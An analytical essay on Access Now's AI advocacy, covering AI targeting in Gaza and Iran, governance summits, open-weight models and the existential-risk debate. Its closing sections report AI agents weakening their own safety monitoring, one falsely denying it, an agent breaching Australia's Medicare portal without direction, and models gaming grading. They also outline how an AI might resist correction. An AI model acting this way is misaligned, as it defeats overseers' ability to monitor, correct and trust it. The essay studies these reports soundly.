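Gospel speeds up the search for targets. +972 reported that before October 2023, the Israeli air force ran out of targets of military value when it attacked 100 to 200 a day, according to Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026). Where's Daddy tracked suspects so that the military could strike them at home. The Israeli military disputes +972's account and describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

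The signatories cite an NBC investigation for the role of two American products in the strikes on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. One is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which puts satellite images, drone video, radar signals and other data on one map, where AI marks possible targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that an officer can then compare the available aircraft or missiles and order a strike from the same screen. The other product is Claude, a language model from Anthropic. In Maven, models of this kind let officers ask questions about the data in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

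Maven's role is well supported. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described it publicly in March. The evidence for what Claude did is weaker. According to OODA Loop, the Washington Post relied on three people familiar with the system, and Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) disputes one account of Claude's role.

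The statement's most quoted figure is that Israel and the US "reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets" in the first 48 hours. US Central Command counted more than 1,250 targets struck by American forces in that time, according to Naval Today's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026). Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, used the phrase "nearly 2,000 targets" for American strikes alone over almost 100 hours, Israel National News reported. The signatories may have merged the two figures. Their total is still plausible, because Airwars conservatively estimates that the two countries together hit about 1,000 targets a day.

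### What the signatories demand

Access Now's original text makes three demands of technology companies and two of states. Amnesty International's copy, *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), places the heading for states too high, so two of the demands on companies appear to be addressed to states.

Companies should:

- neither sign nor carry out contracts with military agencies and armed groups that "commit possible violations of international law" (human rights violations and atrocity crimes among them);
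- not sell, transfer, service or export AI decision-support systems for kill chains and human targeting, a category that covers target generation and remote biometric surveillance;
- not sell or export AI decision-support systems, language models among them, for non-lethal purposes in military decision-making until accountability, meaningful human control, oversight and transparency are possible in line with international law.

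States should:

- halt the use of AI tools, including language models, in military targeting, and ensure that they follow humanitarian and human rights law;
- provide transparency about how they currently use AI in hostilities.

The statement sets conditions for lifting its limit on non-lethal uses, so an army could one day buy a language model for planning its supplies if those conditions were met. It sets none for lifting the halt on targeting, although phrases such as "at present" elsewhere suggest that the signatories might reconsider.

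The first demand on companies is the broadest and the hardest to apply. It covers more than AI, so it would stop a company from selling even payroll software to an army that commits "possible" violations. The signatories do not say who decides what counts as possible, and most armies at war are accused of violations.

### Precision, company limits and the law

Defenders of these systems say that AI helps officers make better decisions. Harding (2026), in *AI at war in Iran*, quotes Cooper as saying that AI lets commanders analyse large volumes of data in seconds, and that a human always makes the final decision on what to strike. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that Maven can speed up targeting without making it less rigorous, because people can check the AI's labels. It cites a series of exercises in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war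 that had more than 2,000 staff.

The exercises measured how much work people could do, so they provide little evidence about whether people avoided civilians. There is still a good argument for the claim. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Software that gathers the data could give them far more time to check each target. But commanders can also use the time saved to attack more targets, and the signatories' case is strongest where they do.

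The companies' own limits would not stop this. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack without human oversight, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports military use of AI in general, according to WBUR (2026). Maven's targeting falls within those limits as long as an officer approves each strike. The signatories quote Anthropic's warning that current AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but object to much more than Anthropic does.

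The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit "any lawful use" of its AI, and declared the company a supply-chain risk when Anthropic refused. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX then agreed to supply AI for classified networks. The episode supports the signatories' view that a company has limited influence over a military customer. It also suggests that refusals by single companies will achieve little, so the demands on states matter more.

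Human Rights Watch, which is not on the list of signatories, also wants an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. Its conditions for ending the moratorium include reliable, traceable systems that work at a pace people can follow. It also asks states to clarify how existing law applies and to identify where they need new law. In its view, an army that chooses a faster method cannot use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. A court could apply that standard to a particular strike much more easily than it could apply the joint statement's broader claim that armies using language models for targeting "arguably cannot" respect the principles sufficiently.

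### AI's effect and commanders' choices

The deadliest known error of the Iran campaign shows how hard it is to isolate AI's effect. On 28 February, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The school had once been part of the adjacent military base, and according to preliminary findings, the error came from old intelligence that still showed it as part of the base. Forecast International reported that satellite images analysed by The New York Times indicated that a fence had separated the school from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016.

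Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and Klare considers AI's role unclear. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls the strike a human error, probably made worse by cuts to the offices that work to prevent civilian harm. It adds that AI tools were almost certainly involved somewhere in the process. Officers with paper maps could have made the same mistake. The time spent checking the target is not public, so it is unclear whether a slower process would have caught the mistake.

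The number of strikes does not settle the question either. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the opening attack followed months and in some cases years of planning against that set of targets, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. At least part of the first day's list therefore existed before the war. Airwars' figures also show that armies with AI tools do not always strike at this pace:

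| Campaign | Forces | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|
| Yemen, 2025 (52 days) | US | Just under 20 |
| Iran, June 2025 (12 days) | Israel | 75 |
| Gaza, first weeks of the war in 2023 | Israel | About 478 |
| Iran, 2026 (first 100 hours) | US and Israel | About 1,000 |

Central Command was already using Maven in 2024, according to CSIS, yet it hit fewer than 20 targets a day in Yemen the next year. The campaigns differed in their aims, distances and number of available targets, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that AI makes a very high pace of strikes possible and that commanders decide whether to strike that fast. They also decide how much risk to civilians they will accept. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement" in Iran, according to Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours*.

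The signatories could answer that commanders will be tempted to use tools that make mass targeting easy. The 20-second reviews in Gaza are evidence for that, if +972's account is right. But the signatories' figure of at least 72,000 Palestinians killed covers the whole war, so it does not show how many died because of AI. To estimate that, investigators would need to know which strikes began with an AI recommendation, how long officers reviewed each recommendation, and how the results compare with other strikes. The militaries have not published such records. Even the leaders of the US House defence committee did not know how the military was using AI in Iran, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*.

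## Access Now on global AI governance and existential risk

Access Now wants global rules on AI that are binding, enforceable and based on human rights law. It argues for them at the UN and at the government AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, none of which has produced a binding agreement.

### Paris, Delhi and Geneva

The AI Action Summit met in Paris in February 2025, the week after Google dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. In a statement of 14 February, Access Now credited France with convening the summit at a crucial time. It welcomed the launch of Current AI, a funding initiative for AI in the public interest, and said the summit's joint declaration had the right intentions.

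Access Now criticised most other aspects of the summit. It said that the declaration contained no tangible action, and that the summit focused on rapid innovation and gave technology companies a prominent role. The organisers invited few civil society groups, especially from the Global Majority, Access Now's term for the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions outside the rich West. A new Coalition for Sustainable AI had no binding duties or funding. Access Now also said that the summit fell short of UN General Assembly resolutions that had already rejected AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. These resolutions are not legally binding, so Access Now was only asking governments to act on positions they had already taken.

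The next summit took place in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. Access Now (2026) announced an evening discussion outside the official programme, on what was "being left unsaid in official rooms", and an official session on AI and cybersecurity, which Mayoral Baños was due to open. No text of his remarks has surfaced. The participants' declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), says that AI will fulfil its promise only when humanity shares the benefits. Access Now lists no statement on the summit's outcome among its AI updates. The sharpest criticism came from its frequent partner Amnesty International, whose *Global/India* (2026) condemned "soft governance instruments" and called for binding limits with clear prohibitions.

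On 7 July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Franco Giandana Gigena, an Argentina-based lawyer and policy analyst, spoke for the organisation. Access Now's *Oral Statement* (2026) makes four points:

- International cooperation should reflect the views of the Global Majority as well as those of the leading AI powers. Developers should share models openly enough, with necessary safeguards, for Global Majority countries to build their own expertise.
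- Governments should adopt binding standards for AI and digital surveillance, which now help to suppress protesters, journalists and human rights defenders.
- The development and use of AI tools that facilitate violations of humanitarian or human rights law should stop, especially in war.
- Global Majority regions and middle powers should pool their resources.

Three weeks before making the Geneva demand on war, Access Now had joined Amnesty in asking states to halt all use of AI in military targeting. The Geneva demand is easier to evade, because a government could accept it and insist that its own tools facilitate no violations.

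The statement also does not specify what form the binding standards should take. MAP-AI's open letter of October 2026, *Centering human rights in AI governance*, is more specific. Its 80 endorsers prefer several coordinated initiatives to one comprehensive treaty with a single global regulator. Several initiatives would be quicker to start, but would let governments join only those that suit them.

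### Openness and misuse

Giandana Gigena returned to the first Geneva point in October with *Openness in AI development* (2026), which presents openness as a path to long-term independence and uses existing projects to show that it can give people more agency over AI. Access Now has also published two posts on LatamGPT, a language model made by and for Latin Americans.

The argument depends on who controls access. People use closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, through the company's website or software, so the company can cut them off. With an open-weight model, they can download the weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned), run the model on their own computers and retrain it. Fortune (2026) reports that the US government unnerved other governments by suspending access to Anthropic's model Mythos.

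Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of how people use open models. A New Zealand broadcaster builds Māori speech models under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them, similar to the arrangement Mayoral Baños sought for his app. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs offline on a phone.

Attackers can download the same models. A company can screen users' questions to a closed model and shut down suspicious accounts. It cannot do either once someone has downloaded the weights, and researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review. In September 2026 Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major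 risk of cyberattacks. In *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, Lopez Conte (2026) finds that policy has not kept pace with the spread of open models among malicious groups.

Most of the most vocal participants in the debate over open and closed AI models have a commercial interest in it. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Nvidia's chief executive wants more open American models, and the company sells the chips used to run both kinds. Mozilla campaigns for openness.

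The danger also varies widely between models. An attacker gains little from software that recognises diseased cassava leaves, so Access Now's case is strongest for small, specialised systems and for regional languages. It is weaker for the largest general models, because a model can't be withdrawn after release if it turns out to be dangerous. But keeping those models closed gives defenders limited time, since Mozilla estimates that the best open models are only about four months behind the closed ones. The delay helps mainly if defenders use it to fix the weaknesses that the closed models find.

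Open weights also provide less independence than they seem to. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A country that downloads one of these models can run and adapt it but cannot rebuild it. Giandana Gigena spoke in Geneva of "meaningful openness". A test of that openness would have to cover data as well as weights. It would also have to specify which safeguards are "necessary", which the Geneva statement does not do.

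### An article from before Mayoral Baños's time

In this debate, existential risk means the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Access Now's *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* attacks the attention paid to this risk. The article appeared on 24 September 2024, a week before Mayoral Baños took over, and Access Now lists it among the posts of Daniel Leufer, the critic of the AI Act. Mayoral Baños inherited this position, and his own statements described earlier do not discuss AI escaping human control.

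Much of the article is about law. It objects to the exemptions in the EU's AI Act and in the treaty on AI and human rights from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Access Now says that negotiators left broad exceptions for national security and defence, and that some wanted to exclude private companies by default. It calls Israel's signature the most egregious double standard, given Israel's use of AI targeting in Gaza. But the treaty does not cover national defence, so Israel could sign it without changing anything in Gaza, and the example is better evidence that the treaty is weak than that Israel broke a promise.

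The article then describes organisations aligned with effective altruism as a growing threat to rights-based rules. It argues that their reasoning conflicts with human rights and that their warnings distract from real harms. It also dismisses "science fiction risks that will never materialize". Someone could accept any one of these three claims and reject the other two.

### Effective altruism and human rights

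Effective altruism is a movement that took shape around 2010 and tries to work out how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good. Many of its members give to malaria prevention or work on animal welfare. Others try to prevent catastrophes such as engineered pandemics or a loss of control over AI, partly because human extinction would also prevent every later generation from living. Very rich donors fund much of this work, so Access Now's term "billionaire-backed" is fair. The article also says that some organisations "at the fringes", which it does not name, have links to racist and eugenicist philosophies. Neither point has any bearing on whether the arguments are right.

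Access Now calls the movement's approach "radically utilitarian". Utilitarians judge an action by its total effect on everyone's wellbeing. If a government can fund only one of two projects, the first might be certain to prevent a faulty hospital algorithm from killing 1,000 patients, while the second would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, the second would save 8,000 lives on average, and far more if future generations count. A strict utilitarian would choose the second. Someone who starts from rights can answer that the patients have a claim on their government now, and that they keep it even if the other project would save more lives on average. The utilitarian calculation also depends on a probability that nobody can measure.

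So there is a conflict over method, but not all effective altruists are strict utilitarians. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, says that people should do good without violating others' rights.

Human rights law also gives governments a reason to prevent extinction. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to life, and the UN committee that interprets it says states must act on reasonably foreseeable threats to life. If AI could foreseeably kill people alive today, states have a duty to prevent it that doesn't depend on utilitarianism. Duties to future people are harder to derive from rights, because those people don't yet exist to hold them. Yet Access Now relies on a similar duty when it objects to AI's damage to the climate, much of which will affect people not yet born.

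The two approaches differ most clearly over what may be sacrificed to prevent a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, an influential writer on existential risk, argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that if a future technology let small groups destroy civilisation, stopping them might require constant surveillance of nearly everyone. To a digital rights organisation, such surveillance would itself be a disaster. Access Now's first claim is a sound objection to that kind of proposal, but not to the concern about extinction itself.

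### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

The AI researcher Timnit Gebru made the distraction argument at Access Now's own summit, RightsCon, in June 2023, as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) recall in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. She questioned how much attention existential worries deserve and saw them as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

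Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on the public. In three online experiments between February and June 2024, they divided 10,800 people in the US and Britain into groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated what AI might do.

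The catastrophic headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how they changed.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
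|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not comparable | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 in the second study suggests distraction. It was borderline after correcting for the large number of hypotheses (adjusted p-value 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third study. The rise of 0.18 is the only clear effect in the table after the same correction. People in all groups of the third study considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

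This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make people forget about bias or job losses. But Access Now's article also complains about "regulatory energy". Legislatures' time and funders' budgets are limited in a way that readers' concern is not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and political agendas.

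There is some evidence that institutions do choose. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This example is mixed, because the institute's new priorities included child sexual abuse, one of the harms Access Now says regulators ignore.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt the usual account of how the distraction works. Critics say that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI companies. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. Critics also say that such talk lets company executives dominate the debate, but academics, politicians and civil society figures also signed the best-known warning. One co-author has a stake in the question because he works at the Future of Life Institute,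 which campaigns on existential risk. Some critics reply that the problem is the executives' motives. *AI and the falling sky* points to the conflict of interest when technology leaders also lead the ethical debate about technology.

Access Now's own article offers little support for the claim. It attributes the gaps in the AI Act and the Council of Europe treaty to security exemptions and industry lobbying, and gives no example of governments dropping a safeguard because they were worried about extinction.

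### Whether the risks will "never materialize"

This is the weakest of the three claims. Access Now offers no argument for "never", and serious sceptics avoid the word. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario" because such a system would face many physical limits and people would have several chances to intervene.

In the standard argument for existential risk from AI, developers fail to specify exactly what they want, so an AI system pursues something slightly different. The system resists correction because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off or changes its goal. If it has also become far more capable than people, they cannot regain control. Separately, people might use AI to make biological or chemical weapons.

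OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 bear on the earlier steps. By 16 October the company had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that on 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be benign over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

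These cases show that agents already act against their operators' intentions and can interfere with the means of catching them, which was still a prediction when Access Now published its article. They do not show that the agents wanted to escape control. Nor do they show that the agents could have stayed outside it, since OpenAI found out what they had done. A count of 19 also cannot establish how common such behaviour is without the number of tasks the agents carried out. These incidents are still a long way from human extinction, and the size of that gap depends mostly on how capable and how widely trusted future systems become.

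Some experts think it is closing quickly. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, spoke in November of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as quoted by Forbes Australia in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. His forecast is a judgment, and a takeover need not end in extinction. But he knows the training methods well and describes a mechanism that researchers can look for, so it is no longer reasonable to call the concern "science fiction".

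### What both camps ask for

One of OpenAI's incidents would trouble both camps. In June 2026 an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the government was not told until September, according to Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. People worried about loss of control would focus on the agent accessing a system nobody had directed it to, while digital rights lawyers would focus on the threat to the privacy of medical records and the three-month delay in telling the government. Both would want a legal duty to report such incidents promptly.

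Their demands overlap elsewhere too. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 and supported by many people who worry about catastrophe, asks governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its examples include mass surveillance and social scoring as well as AI systems that copy themselves without permission. Access Now's 2024 article asks the UN to define and prohibit uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, such as biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned for years against autonomous weapons, and the MAP-AI letter takes a similar position on human rights grounds. The letter welcomes the growing attention to AI's risks, including warnings from company leaders and employees, provided that these reinforce, and do not displace, concern about documented harms.

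In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a second call, which goes further by proposing a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public strongly supports it. It is unclear whether Access Now signed either call. The proposed ban resembles Access Now's own thinking in one respect, since both would forbid a technology until its makers can show that it is acceptable, instead of waiting for victims to prove harm.

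Openness is harder to agree on. People who fear catastrophic misuse often want the most capable models kept closed, which would leave the Global Majority dependent on a few foreign companies. But Access Now does not favour releasing everything. In the 2024 article, it complained that companies eager to release untested products were distorting the open-source movement's standards. Requiring the most capable models to be tested before anyone publishes their weights would partly address both concerns, as long as the companies that sell closed models did not run the tests.
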